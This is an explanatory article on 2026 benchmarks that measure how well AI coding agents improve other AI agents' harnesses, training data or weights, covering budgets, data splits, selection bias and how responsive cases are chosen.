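# Benchmarks for AI systems that optimise other AI systems

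## Optimisers, target agents and harnesses

An optimiser benchmark measures how well one AI system can improve another. The system under test, the optimiser, is usually a language model working through a coding tool. It edits a second AI system that does some job badly, using the scores from a limited number of trial runs. Software that the optimiser cannot access then scores the edited system on tasks the optimiser never saw. The optimiser's result is the improvement over the starting version. Research groups in the United States and China published at least five benchmarks roughly like this in 2026.

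These benchmarks matter because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. *ImportAI 449* (Import AI, March 2026) reports that agents' scores at post-training other models (the later stage of training, which turns a raw language model into a useful one) rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 in roughly six months. By November, *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) had found one agent that matched or beat human-built systems on all six of its AI-development tasks. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats agents that build agents as a testable proxy for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve AI systems without human intervention.

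### One small agent, and another that edits it

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) has four tasks, one of which, OfficeQA, starts from a question-answering agent written in about 130 lines of Python. The program sends a language model a question with generic instructions (the system prompt) and offers it three tools, which are functions the model can ask the program to run. When the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, for at most 24 turns. Ursekar and colleagues deliberately left the program untuned, and it scores about 0.34 out of 1 on the hidden test questions.

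A coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands, can then be told to raise that program's score. The agent can run the program on a batch of questions and look at what went wrong. It might find that the program often reaches its 24-turn limit before its model settles on an answer, or that the model finds the right figure but reports it in the wrong units. The agent then raises the limit or adds a line about units to the system prompt, runs the batch again and compares the results. Ursekar and colleagues listed eight parts of the program that could be changed in this way for OfficeQA, including the turn limit, the tool definitions, the retry policy and the way the program extracts a final answer from the model's reply.

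The whole question-answering system is the *target agent*. The language model inside it is the *target model*, and the code around that model (prompts, tools, memory, control flow) is the *harness*. The 130-line starting version is the *seed harness*, and every edited version is a *candidate*. A *case* is one question that the target agent attempts. A *verifier*, which may be an ordinary program or another language model, scores the attempt. The coding agent is the *optimiser*.

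The optimiser has a harness too, which is easy to overlook. A language model cannot open a file or run a command by itself; a program has to do that for it. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are programs of this sort, and each is a harness in the same sense as the 130 lines. So there are two language models and two harnesses in play:

| | Language model | Harness |
|---|---|---|
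| **Target agent** | The target model answers the questions. The benchmark fixes it. | The 130-line program. The optimiser edits it. |
| **Optimiser** | The optimiser model studies failures and writes the edits. | The optimiser's own harness, such as Claude Code or Codex. It stays the same throughout a run. |

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, put the same arrangement in symbols. At iteration $t$, the target agent is the pair $(\pi, H_t)$, a model and its harness, and the optimiser is the pair $(E, \mathcal{H}_{\text{evo}})$. Only $H_t$ has a time index, because the other three parts stay fixed during a run. Huang and colleagues call $E$ the "evolver" and $\pi$ the "policy model", while Lu and colleagues call the optimiser a "meta-agent".

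Keeping the four parts separate matters because any of them can change the final score. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold gap in performance on a single benchmark from changing the harness around a fixed model. A team that reports a large improvement may therefore have a good optimiser model, a good coding tool, or just a target agent that was easy to improve. Ursekar and colleagues deal with this by fixing the target model for each task and running every optimiser model with both a shared coding tool, opencode, and the model developer's own tool.

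### Why the cases come in separate sets

A programmer can check an edit to ordinary code by running a test suite. Checking an edit to a harness is much more expensive because the target model's output varies between runs, so the only way to estimate the edit's effect is to run the agent over many cases. Using the same cases for tuning and scoring distorts the estimate in predictable ways. The standard remedy in machine learning is to divide the cases into three sets that do not overlap.

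The *development split* is for diagnosis, so the optimiser can read its cases and the records of failed attempts. The *validation split* is for choosing among candidates. The *test split* is for the final score, and the optimiser never has access to it.

A development score is unreliable because edits can fit the particular cases that prompted them. If a third of the development questions concern one awkwardly formatted table, an optimiser that adds a paragraph on reading that table will raise the score substantially, but the paragraph won't help with other questions. This is overfitting, which *Analysis of the AutoML Challenge Series 2015–2018* (Guyon, Sun-Hosoya and colleagues, 2019) defines as producing models that do well on training data and poorly on unseen data.

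Validation scores can be inflated even if the optimiser never reads a validation question. If a target agent answers each question correctly half the time, at random, luck alone gives its score on a 50-question validation split a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50}$, or about 7 percentage points. If an optimiser then tries twenty edits that have no effect and keeps the version with the highest score, that version will on average score about 63% on the validation split and 50% on fresh questions. The 13-point gap is *selection bias*, which arises because choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones.

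Selection bias gets worse as more candidates are tried. Guyon and colleagues treat the choice among models as a multiple-testing problem, in which the error bars on predicted performance widen as the number of models tried increases. The effect is probably visible in HarnessOpt-Bench, where most submitted candidates scored lower on the test split than the best validation score of the same run. Ursekar and colleagues conclude only that the visible best score is optimistic, because their data cannot separate selection bias from a difference in difficulty between the two splits.

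### Prompt tuners, evolutionary search and coding agents

Optimisers differ in which parts of a harness they can change and in how much of the search the language model runs. Prompt tuners are the most restricted. *DSPy* (2023) introduced a way of writing a language-model pipeline as a set of modules, each with a short declaration of its inputs and outputs. A compiler then generates the prompts, which programmers would otherwise write by trial and error, and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. A tuner of this kind could rewrite the OfficeQA agent's system prompt and add worked examples, but it would not change the 24-turn loop or the code of the three tools.

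Evolutionary search gives the language model a larger role within a procedure that people designed. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to some problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model alters some of the better programs and an evaluator, typically provided by the user, scores the results. The surrounding algorithm handles every step other than altering the programs.

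*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to prompts. It first divides the training cases into a feedback set and a selection set. On each iteration, the algorithm picks an existing version of the system at random, favouring versions that hold the top score on many selection cases. It runs that version on a small batch from the feedback set and records what happened. A language model then reads the current prompt, the records, the scores and any comments from the verifier, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same batch, the algorithm scores it on the selection set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average score on the selection set. GEPA is a prompt tuner like DSPy because it edits only prompts, but its search method is similar to AlphaEvolve's.

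Coding agents can run the whole search. In Lee and colleagues' system, a coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) can read a folder containing the source code, scores and execution records of every earlier candidate. It chooses what to read, works out why things failed and writes new harnesses, through small edits or complete rewrites. A simple outer loop evaluates each new harness and files the results. Lee and colleagues say earlier methods worked with between 100 and 30,000 tokens of context per step (a token is a word or part of one), whereas a single evaluation in their own settings can produce up to 10 million. No model can take in that much at once, so the agent reads selected files, a median of 82 per iteration in the most demanding setting. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

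*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) lets the optimiser control even the optimisation loop. The software around the optimiser saves each edit as a snapshot, runs evaluations on request and deducts them from a budget. The optimiser can look at cases, change any part of the target agent's code that the rules leave open, test a change, undo it or stop. As comparisons, the team ran GEPA and a version of their own coding agent that could edit only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters. Both could change the same components, so any difference in their results would come from the search method.

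Which of the three approaches works best depends mainly on how much a reliable evaluation costs. Ursekar and colleagues argue in the HarnessOpt-Bench paper that when evaluations are cheap, an optimiser can try many candidates and keep the best one instead of thinking carefully about each. When evaluations are slow, costly and noisy, it has to learn more from the evidence it already has. They chose tasks with expensive evaluations for that reason, but their rules allow any optimiser that stays within the budget, edits the seed harness and nominates one final candidate.

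### From AutoML competitions to agents that build agents

The basic design is about a decade older than the current benchmarks. AutoML, short for automated machine learning, aims to build software that can produce a good predictive model for any dataset without an expert's help. In the ChaLearn AutoML Challenge of 2015 and 2016, Guyon and colleagues ran entrants' code without human intervention on datasets whose identity they concealed, usually with 20 minutes per dataset. *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (Liu, Pavao and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor that separated practice from judgement more sharply. For four months, entrants could submit several times a day and see their scores on five practice datasets. Since so many submissions would let entrants tailor their programs to those five, the final ranking used a single submission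 and ten new datasets. This safeguard had limits, because all of the top nine teams had hard-coded a separate approach for each type of data, and Liu and colleagues expected such programs to fail on types the competition had not included, such as other sensor data.

People wrote the optimisers in those competitions, but in 2024 language-model agents took the entrants' place. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, turned 75 contests from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, into tasks for agents, with up to 24 hours for each. The agent trains a model and submits its predictions, and the score depends on where those predictions would have placed among the human entrants. Kaggle shows a public leaderboard during a contest and keeps a private one for the final result. MLE-bench uses the private one because human submissions had sometimes overfitted the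 public one. RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR published the same year, covers research engineering more broadly. According to Zhou and colleagues, it requires agents to write core components themselves, which MLE-bench does not. In the 2026 benchmarks, agents usually produce another agent rather than a set of predictions.

Ursekar and colleagues at Scale AI released the first of the five benchmarks, VeRO, in February 2026. It combines software with a suite of target agents for mathematics, tool use, question answering and coding. The Meta-Agent Challenge, published in June by Lu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ant Group, has a coding agent write a complete target agent in each of five domains, within 12 or 24 hours. HarnessOpt-Bench, which Scale AI published in August, builds on VeRO's infrastructure and gives every optimiser the same four seed harnesses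 and the same allowance of trial evaluations. Evo-Bench, published the same month by Huang and colleagues at Renmin University of China and the recruitment company BOSS Zhipin, has the optimiser develop one general-purpose harness for search, office and general tasks. Singularity-Bench, published in November by Carnegie Mellon University, NVIDIA and others, has the broadest scope. Building a coding agent's harness is one of its six tasks, and the others range from training a language model from scratch to managing a cluster that serves 28 models.

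## What the optimiser may change and what it may spend

Every optimiser benchmark must specify which parts of the target agent the optimiser may edit and how much testing it may do before it submits a result. In the HarnessOpt-Bench paper, Ursekar and colleagues express both limits as a constrained optimisation problem. The other benchmarks fit roughly the same form, but their limits on the search differ, and sometimes the optimiser improves something other than a harness.

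### The optimisation problem

A harness $H$ is a folder of code that runs as a program. The optimiser may edit, add or delete any files in it except a few protected ones, as long as the benchmark can still start the program in the same way. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harnesses that meet these conditions, and $H_0$ is the seed.

Three things stay fixed whatever the optimiser does, because changing any of them would change the task. Ursekar and colleagues group them as $\theta = (\mathcal{M}, E, V)$. $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models that the harness may call, which in HarnessOpt-Bench contains one model per task. $E$ is the environment in which the target agent attempts each case, including whether the agent has web access. $V$ is the verifier, which gives a finished attempt a score between 0 and 1.

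The true score of a harness on a set of cases $\mathcal{D}$ is an average:

$$S(H; \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}_{\tau} \big[ V(\tau, x) \big]$$

Here $x$ is a case, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of cases, and $\tau$ is the record of one attempt. The same harness can produce different records for the same case, so the formula averages over the possible attempts at each case ($\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$) and then over the cases.

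Testing costs something. The optimiser's $j$-th request for an evaluation has a cost $c_j$, which is a list of numbers because one evaluation uses up several resources at once. Running a candidate on all 49 development questions of the OfficeQA task, for example, costs one evaluation call, one full pass over the development split, and however many tokens the target model gets through. The budget $B$ is a list of limits, one for each resource. The optimiser's goal is then

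$$\max_{H \in \mathcal{H}} \; \big[ S(H; \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}) - S(H_0; \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}) \big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j c_j \leq B$$

The optimiser should find the harness that improves most on the seed over the hidden test cases without exceeding any of the limits. The inequality applies to each resource separately, so an optimiser that has used up its passes can't make up for them with spare tokens. Subtracting the seed's score expresses the result as an improvement, but doesn't change which harness is best, because that score is a constant. The task is harder because the optimiser never observes the quantity it is supposed to maximise and has to estimate it from the other two splits.

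The protocol, which the paper sets out as Algorithm 1, goes as follows:

1. The pool of candidates, $\mathcal{C}$, starts with only the seed $H_0$ in it.
2. As long as the optimiser has budget left and has not nominated a candidate, it can make either of two moves.
   - It can commit an edited harness $H'$, which adds that version to the pool.
   - It can ask for an evaluation. It picks any harness $H$ in the pool and any set of cases $Q$ from the development or validation split. The evaluation server runs the harness on those cases and produces an estimated score, $\hat{s}$, together with the detailed outcomes and records, $\varphi$. A disclosure policy, $\pi$, determines how much of this the optimiser sees: everything on development cases, and only the average score on validation cases.
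3. The optimiser nominates one candidate from the pool, $H^+$.
4. The server runs $H^+$ on the test cases.
5. The benchmark reports the normalised gain $g$, the share of the available room for improvement that $H^+$ captured.

Only evaluations count against the budget. An optimiser can write fifty versions of a harness without using any of it, but it learns how well they work only by testing them. It may also test the same candidate twice, so it has to decide whether to use the next evaluation on a new idea or on retesting an old one. Because the seed stays in the pool, an optimiser whose edits all seem to have failed can nominate the seed and finish no worse than it started. Several runs ended this way, including one that had made seven edits.

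### Why the target model stays fixed

The easiest way to improve an agent is often to give it a better model. Huang and colleagues ran the unedited Evo-Bench seed harness with three target models. It scored 13.9 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 29.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 38.0 with GLM-5.2. Their main experiment used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so an optimiser free to switch to GLM-5.2 could have gained 8.3 points from the switch alone. The weakest optimiser in that experiment, Gemma-4-31B, gained 6.2 points from a full run of harness edits.

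A benchmark that let the optimiser switch to a stronger model would mostly measure whether the optimiser had thought of doing so. For this reason, VeRO (Ursekar and colleagues) restricts which models a candidate may call, and gives upgrading to a stronger model as its example of a trivial solution. Lu and colleagues treat unauthorised use of a stronger model as one of the two main threats to the Meta-Agent Challenge, because it would make comparisons between optimisers meaningless.

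Even when the target model is fixed, the target agent can use it more heavily. In the OfficeQA harness, the optimiser can change the reasoning effort, which controls how long the target model works on a problem before it answers. A candidate could also call the model several times for each question and combine the answers. The Meta-Agent Challenge limits the finished target agent's model calls, tokens and time during the final test, separately from the limits on development. Lu and colleagues say the quotas are meant to stop agents from winning through excessive sampling. HarnessOpt-Bench caps the target model's tokens during the search and keeps whatever time limit the source dataset sets for each case.

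### Four ways to limit the search

The four benchmarks in which the optimiser improves or builds an agent's harness limit the search in different units.

| Benchmark | Limits on the search | What goes to the final test |
|---|---|---|
| **VeRO** | 8 evaluation runs, each over a full set of 46 to 100 cases | The version with the best validation score, in most tasks |
| **HarnessOpt-Bench** | Four full passes over each visible split, a cap on evaluation calls, a cap on target-model tokens | The candidate that the optimiser nominates |
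| **Meta-Agent Challenge** | 12 or 24 hours, depending on the domain, plus quotas on model calls and tokens | The agent program as it stands when development ends |
| **Evo-Bench** | 20 rounds, 1,000 optimiser steps and 48 hours | The last version of the harness |

In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues found that the median run used 8 evaluation calls, or 4% of the number allowed, but 82% of its case allowance. In 55 of 100 runs the optimiser used up the case allowance on at least one split. In practice, then, the case allowance of four passes limits the optimiser more than the call cap does. The paper gives the call cap as 100 per split when describing the protocol and as 200 when analysing the runs. The experiments probably used 200, since 8 calls are 4% of that, but even with a cap of 100 the median run would have used only 8% of its calls.

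On OfficeQA, which has 49 development and 98 validation questions, four passes allow only 196 development attempts and 392 validation attempts. If the target agent gets about half the questions right, a score from one full validation pass has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The optimiser can measure four candidates that precisely, or it can test sixteen on a quarter of the questions each, which doubles the standard deviation to about 10 points. It has to trade the number of candidates against precision, and a poor choice leaves it with either few ideas tested or many scores that it cannot tell apart. The Terminal-Bench task, in which the target agent works at a command line, has only 36 validation cases, so even a full pass can have a standard deviation of 8 points.

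HarnessOpt-Bench meters the optimiser's inference but does not limit it, although the software would allow a cap. Ursekar and colleagues say their results therefore estimate what optimisers can achieve when reasoning is not the scarce resource. Having little evidence and unlimited inference favours an optimiser that learns a lot from each test. They also say they count the budget in calls and cases to avoid implicitly favouring optimisers with more compute. This is only partly convincing, because this budget gives every optimiser the same amount of evidence but still lets one use far more inference than another to interpret it.

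In Evo-Bench, every optimiser had the same limits on rounds, steps and hours, but Huang and colleagues report that inference cost more than $500 per run for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than $1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

VeRO's budget is the simplest. In the main study the optimiser gets eight runs, each covering a whole split, so it cannot gain extra runs by testing on fewer cases. The eight runs total 400 to 800 attempts by the target agent. Ursekar and colleagues also tried budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 runs, repeating each three times. On GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps and tools to answer, the held-out score rose from 0.119 with two runs to 0.195 with eight, then fell to 0.170 with thirty-two. On a simulated retail help desk, it kept rising, from 0.412 to 0.528. The budget made no visible difference on graduate-level science questions and mathematics problems, and the team concluded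 that the target model was the limit there. They link the drop on GAIA to a tendency for long searches to drift towards small prompt changes, but with only three repetitions the decline could also be partly noise.

The VeRO team ran into two drawbacks of counting evaluations. The first is that some evaluations are much more expensive than others. One full pass over the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 cost about $180 with their chosen target model, so for that study they counted cases instead, and allowed 89 or 178. The second is that a candidate can use ten times as many tokens per case as another and still use the same amount of the optimiser's budget. The team lists the lack of a token or cost limit among the study's main weaknesses. HarnessOpt-Bench counts both cases and tokens.

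The Meta-Agent Challenge gives the optimiser 12 hours for mathematics, science questions and competitive programming, and 24 hours for software engineering and command-line work, where each test takes longer. In the 12-hour domains, the target model runs on a single GPU reserved for that run. A slow target agent therefore leaves time for fewer tests, which gives the optimiser an incentive to make it fast as well as accurate. The optimiser also benefits from planning, because a long evaluation started two hours before the end may finish too late for it to act on the result.

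Evo-Bench gives optimisers the most evidence. Each round tests the current harness on 160 validation tasks, so 20 rounds allow 3,200 task evaluations, more than five times the OfficeQA allowance. This should reward persistence, but only GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.7 Code used all 20 rounds. Most of the others stopped early, because they submitted code that did not work or got stuck in repetitive reasoning. The last version goes to the final test, so an optimiser also has to notice when a late change has made the harness worse, and undo it.

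Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 half, three quarters and all of the standard budget, and both scored higher with each increase. For Qwen3.7-Max, the evidence that the last increase helped is weak. Its full-budget run stopped after 15 rounds and about 200 steps, which the three-quarter budget would also have allowed. The team ran each experiment only once, so unless the extra 12 hours made the difference, the improvement may just be variation between runs.

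### From hyperparameters to the whole development stack

In the same formal problem, $H$ can also stand for something other than a harness, such as a training dataset or a model's weights. Benchmark designers disagree about how much of the system an agent should be allowed to change. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, argue that when an agent controls the data, the training code and the evaluation set-up together, nobody can tell which of its decisions produced the score. Zhou and colleagues accept that a narrow task makes failures easier to interpret, but object that for a strong agent it reduces AI development to adjusting an existing system, when the larger improvements may lie in parts the agent is not allowed to change. A narrow benchmark is probably better for ranking optimisers, but it provides little evidence of how much of AI development an agent could take over.

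#### Hyperparameters

The narrowest of these tasks is choosing hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that researchers fix before a model trains. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks built from public research repositories in areas such as computer vision, time-series forecasting and reinforcement learning. For each task, it lists the settings the optimiser may change and their permitted values. The data, metric and evaluation code stay the same.

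The optimiser starts with the result of a baseline run, then proposes five configurations one after another. Before each proposal, it can read the settings, scores and logs of every earlier run. To reduce costs, each run gets about a tenth of the training used in the original experiment. For comparison, standard search algorithms, including random search, get the same number of tries.

AgentHPOBench scores the fifth configuration, even if an earlier one did better, so an optimiser that finds its best settings on the third try has to return to them, or to something close, on the fifth. The benchmark has no equivalent of a hidden test split, because the optimiser sees the metric it is scored on after each run.

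#### Training data

In RSIBench-Data, the optimiser's job is to write the examples from which a model learns. The target model is always Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. In each attempt $t$, the optimiser submits a dataset $D_t$ and a training configuration $c_t$, chosen from a list of permitted options, and a shared service produces the new model:

$$M_t = \text{Train}(M_0, D_t; c_t)$$

The service uses LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. Every attempt starts again from the base model $M_0$, so the optimiser carries over only what it has learned about which data work. A separate service then tests the new model on one of six benchmarks in software engineering, command-line work, science or mathematics. After its last attempt, the optimiser picks one of its trained models for the official score.

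Each run has a limit of 16 hours and $500 of training and sampling costs. Meng and colleagues found that most runs stayed far below both limits. The median run took 6.55 hours and spent $62.51 on 4.5 valid attempts, and the most expensive one spent $363.77. The budget rarely constrained the runs, and the differences between them came from how the optimiser decided when to stop. The official test reruns the tasks that the optimiser used to choose its model, so, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, the scores do not measure performance on new tasks.

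#### Model weights

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimiser much more freedom. It pairs each of four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with each of seven benchmarks, which range from school arithmetic to medical advice, for a total of 28 assignments. In each, a coding agent has 10 hours on one H100 GPU, a common data-centre chip, to train the model to do as well as possible on the benchmark. The agent has internet access and can use any data and any training method, but it receives no starter code.

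The agent may not train on the benchmark's test data, alter the evaluation code, or submit any model other than a trained version of the one it received. The ban on other models, like the fixed target model in HarnessOpt-Bench, prevents an agent from raising its score by substituting a stronger model. The developers' own fully trained versions of the four models averaged 51.1% on the benchmarks, against 7.5% for the base models. No agent's average after 10 hours of training came close to 51.1%, so submitting the developers' versions would have beaten any entry that followed the rules. A language model checks each run for violations, and any run in which it finds one receives the base model's score.

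In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train the model Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. It began with about 203,000 training examples, and the training was only 38% complete when it hit a time limit after almost six hours. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a shorter training run. It had time for one more attempt, with 30,000 examples, and the model's score went from 0 to 37.3%. If the agent had estimated the training time better at the start, it would have had several more hours for experiments.

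In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) applied the protocol to agents based on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By then much of the work had shifted to the optimiser's harness. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise PostTrainBench scores by adding structure to the agent's working process. One of them, AutoTrainess, gives the agent explicit workflows for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and record-keeping. Scores from such systems are not comparable with those of the same model in an ordinary coding tool.

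#### Six layers of the stack

Singularity-Bench covers most of what a company does to produce an AI agent. Zhou and colleagues divide the process into six layers and set one task for each. The agent being tested starts from a minimal codebase, without internet access, and the benchmark compares its result with mature software or a published method on identical hardware.

| Layer | What the agent has to do | Resources | Human-built comparison |
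|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-training** | Train a language model from scratch, to predict unseen web text as well as possible | 4 GPUs, 12 hours | The OLMo 2 training recipe |
| **Mid-training** | Continue training a 1-billion-parameter model, so that it gains as much as possible from a later stage | 4 GPUs, 12 hours | A published mixture of mathematics, code and science data |
| **Post-training** | Turn a model into a coding agent through reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 4 GPUs, 12 hours | Miles |
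| **Inference** | Write the software that runs a 320-billion-parameter model for many users, and earn as much simulated income as possible | 4 GPUs, 12 hours | SGLang |
| **Agent harness** | Write a coding agent's harness | 1 GPU, 6 hours | Claude Code |
| **Cluster management** | Share out GPUs among 28 models so that requests finish on time | 16 GPUs, 4 hours | NVIDIA Dynamo |

Even these open-ended tasks have restrictions, mostly to rule out shortcuts. After mid-training, every submitted model goes through the same five-hour reinforcement-learning stage, and only the accuracy after that stage counts. The agent cannot see the benchmarks that measure this accuracy. In post-training, the agent may use only reinforcement learning, because training on a stronger model's answers would be an easier way to get a high score. The inference software must keep at least 95% of the reference accuracy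 on a hidden test, so that the agent cannot gain by serving a worse model faster.

The harness task is the closest to HarnessOpt-Bench, but the agent writes the harness from scratch, using only Python's standard library and up to five million chat tokens for testing. The benchmark then runs the harness with three models on five programming tasks, whereas HarnessOpt-Bench uses one target model per task. A harness that suits only one model should therefore do less well here.

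The wider scope requires a lot of compute. Evaluating one agent on all six tasks takes about 350 GPU-hours, and Zhou and colleagues used roughly 4,000 to test eleven agents.

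## Choosing the tasks, the splits and the starting harness

A case helps to compare optimisers only if a better harness changes its outcome. If the target model passes or fails a case regardless of the harness, that case adds the same amount to every optimiser's score. Designers also need a starting harness that leaves room for improvement.

VeRO shows the effect of keeping tasks whose scores barely respond to optimisation. Ursekar and colleagues ran eight optimiser configurations on five tasks. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the starting harness scored 0.87 and the eight configurations averaged between 0.86 and 0.88, so the task barely helps to rank the optimisers. On the simulated retail help desk, where the starting harness scored 0.38, the averages ranged from 0.38 to 0.55. The team concludes from the flat MATH results that editing a harness helps more when the work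 requires tools. Including MATH is reasonable in a study of where harnesses matter, but in a ranking of optimisers, tasks like it dilute the differences in the overall average.

One remedy is to adjust the target model. Ursekar and colleagues chose each target model for HarnessOpt-Bench so that the seed would score somewhere in the middle of the range. Another is to filter the questions. VeRO takes its factual questions from SimpleQA and keeps only the 171, out of roughly 800, that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all got wrong when asked directly. The seed, which runs the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with a Wikipedia tool, scored 0.61 on this task, so the code around the model clearly matters for these questions.

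### How Evo-Bench selects its cases

Evo-Bench measures separately how each case responds to harnesses of varying quality. Huang and colleagues produced these harnesses on tasks unrelated to the benchmark, since otherwise a case might have looked responsive only because an optimiser had fitted a harness to it.

Evo-Bench started from 11,322 search, office and general tasks taken from other datasets, including anonymised company workflows. It kept 320 of them, favouring tasks on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the benchmark's usual target model, scored low and took many steps. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2) each improved the seed harness on those 320 tasks, with the same target model and budget as in the benchmark. These runs produced 73 tested harnesses, of which 65 were distinct. A clustering procedure picked three from each run, including the final version,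 to cover a range of designs.

Huang and colleagues ran the resulting 12 harnesses on 2,329 candidate cases from five public benchmarks. BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, make up the search domain. GDPval and APEX-Agents cover office work, and Claw-Eval covers general agent tasks. The sensitivity of a case $x$ is

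$$\text{Sens}(x) = \text{corr}_h\big(m_h(x),\; Q_h^{(-x)}\big)$$

Here $m_h(x)$ is the score of harness $h$ on case $x$, and $Q_h^{(-x)}$ is its average score on all the other cases. The correlation is taken over the 12 harnesses. It is close to 1 if good harnesses tend to solve the case and poor ones tend to fail it. The average leaves out $x$ because including the case's own score would inflate the correlation.

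A small example with four harnesses shows how this works. Suppose their averages on the other cases are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness 3 | Harness 4 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average on other cases** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| **Case A** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| **Case B** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Case C** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.45 |

For case A, the scores differ from their mean of 0.5 by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the averages differ from their mean of 0.35 by −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The products of the paired deviations add up to 0.2. The squared deviations add up to 1 for the scores and 0.05 for the averages, so the correlation is $0.2 / \sqrt{1 \times 0.05} \approx 0.89$. All three cases have the same pass rate and variance, but only case A separates good harnesses from poor ones, which is why Huang and colleagues rejected the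 simpler rule of choosing the cases whose scores vary most.

They removed the 397 cases with zero or negative sensitivity, grouped the rest by difficulty (one minus the average score over the 12 harnesses), and took the most sensitive cases from each group. They then divided each group at random between the validation and test splits, so that both have the same mix of easy and hard cases.

| Source | Candidates | Removed | Validation + test | Average score, all candidates | Average score, selected |
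|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BrowseComp** | 768 | 47 (6%) | 32 + 128 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| **HLE** | 768 | 62 (8%) | 32 + 128 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| **APEX-Agents** | 421 | 133 (32%) | 32 + 64 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| **GDPval** | 215 | 95 (44%) | 32 + 64 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Claw-Eval** | 157 | 60 (38%) | 32 + 64 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| **Total** | 2,329 | 397 (17%) | 160 + 448 | | |

Huang and colleagues needed 96 Claw-Eval cases spread over the difficulty groups, and only 97 had positive sensitivity. Some groups had too few of these, so the researchers filled the gaps with eight cases whose sensitivity was slightly negative.

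### What the selection does to the scores

The removal rates suggest that the method works better for some sources than for others. If a case's outcome did not depend on harness quality, its measured sensitivity would be zero or negative about half the time. The rates for BrowseComp and HLE are far below that, so most of their cases probably do respond to harness quality. GDPval's rate is 44%, which is close to what chance would produce.

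Twelve harnesses are also too few to estimate a single case's sensitivity reliably. With 12 pairs of scores, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the average sensitivities Huang and colleagues report for the five sources range from 0.26 to 0.39. Choosing the cases with the highest measured sensitivity therefore includes some that scored high by chance, the same selection bias that inflates an optimiser's best validation score. This weakens the signal but shouldn't favour one optimiser over another.

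A more systematic problem is that the measure probably favours web search. BrowseComp and HLE supply two thirds of the candidates, so if every case counts equally in $Q$, a "good" harness is mostly one that is good at searching. An office case that rewards careful spreadsheet work could then look unresponsive and drop out. The high removal rates for GDPval and APEX-Agents fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that office work depends less on the harness. The human-built office harness that Huang and colleagues used for comparison scored only 5.5 points above the seed on the selected office cases, whereas the human-built search harness scored 35 points above the seed on search.

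Selecting responsive cases makes gains larger than they would be on an ordinary mix of tasks. Suppose half the cases in a workload respond to the harness, and a new harness solves an extra 20% of those. The gain is 10 points on the full workload, but 20 on a benchmark of only responsive cases. Evo-Bench's selected cases are also harder than the pool they come from, as the table shows, which leaves more points to gain. Neither effect distorts the ranking of optimisers much, since they all face the same cases. But the top optimiser's 16.6-point gain is not an estimate of what it would add on the five source benchmarks as published.

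Sensitivity also depends on the target model. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared models under seven harnesses and found that models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Cases that are sensitive to the harness when DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the target model may therefore not be with a stronger one. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they reran two optimisers from scratch with other target models, the average gain was about 15 points with the weakest target model, 13 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8 with GLM-5.2, the strongest. Each figure averages only two runs.

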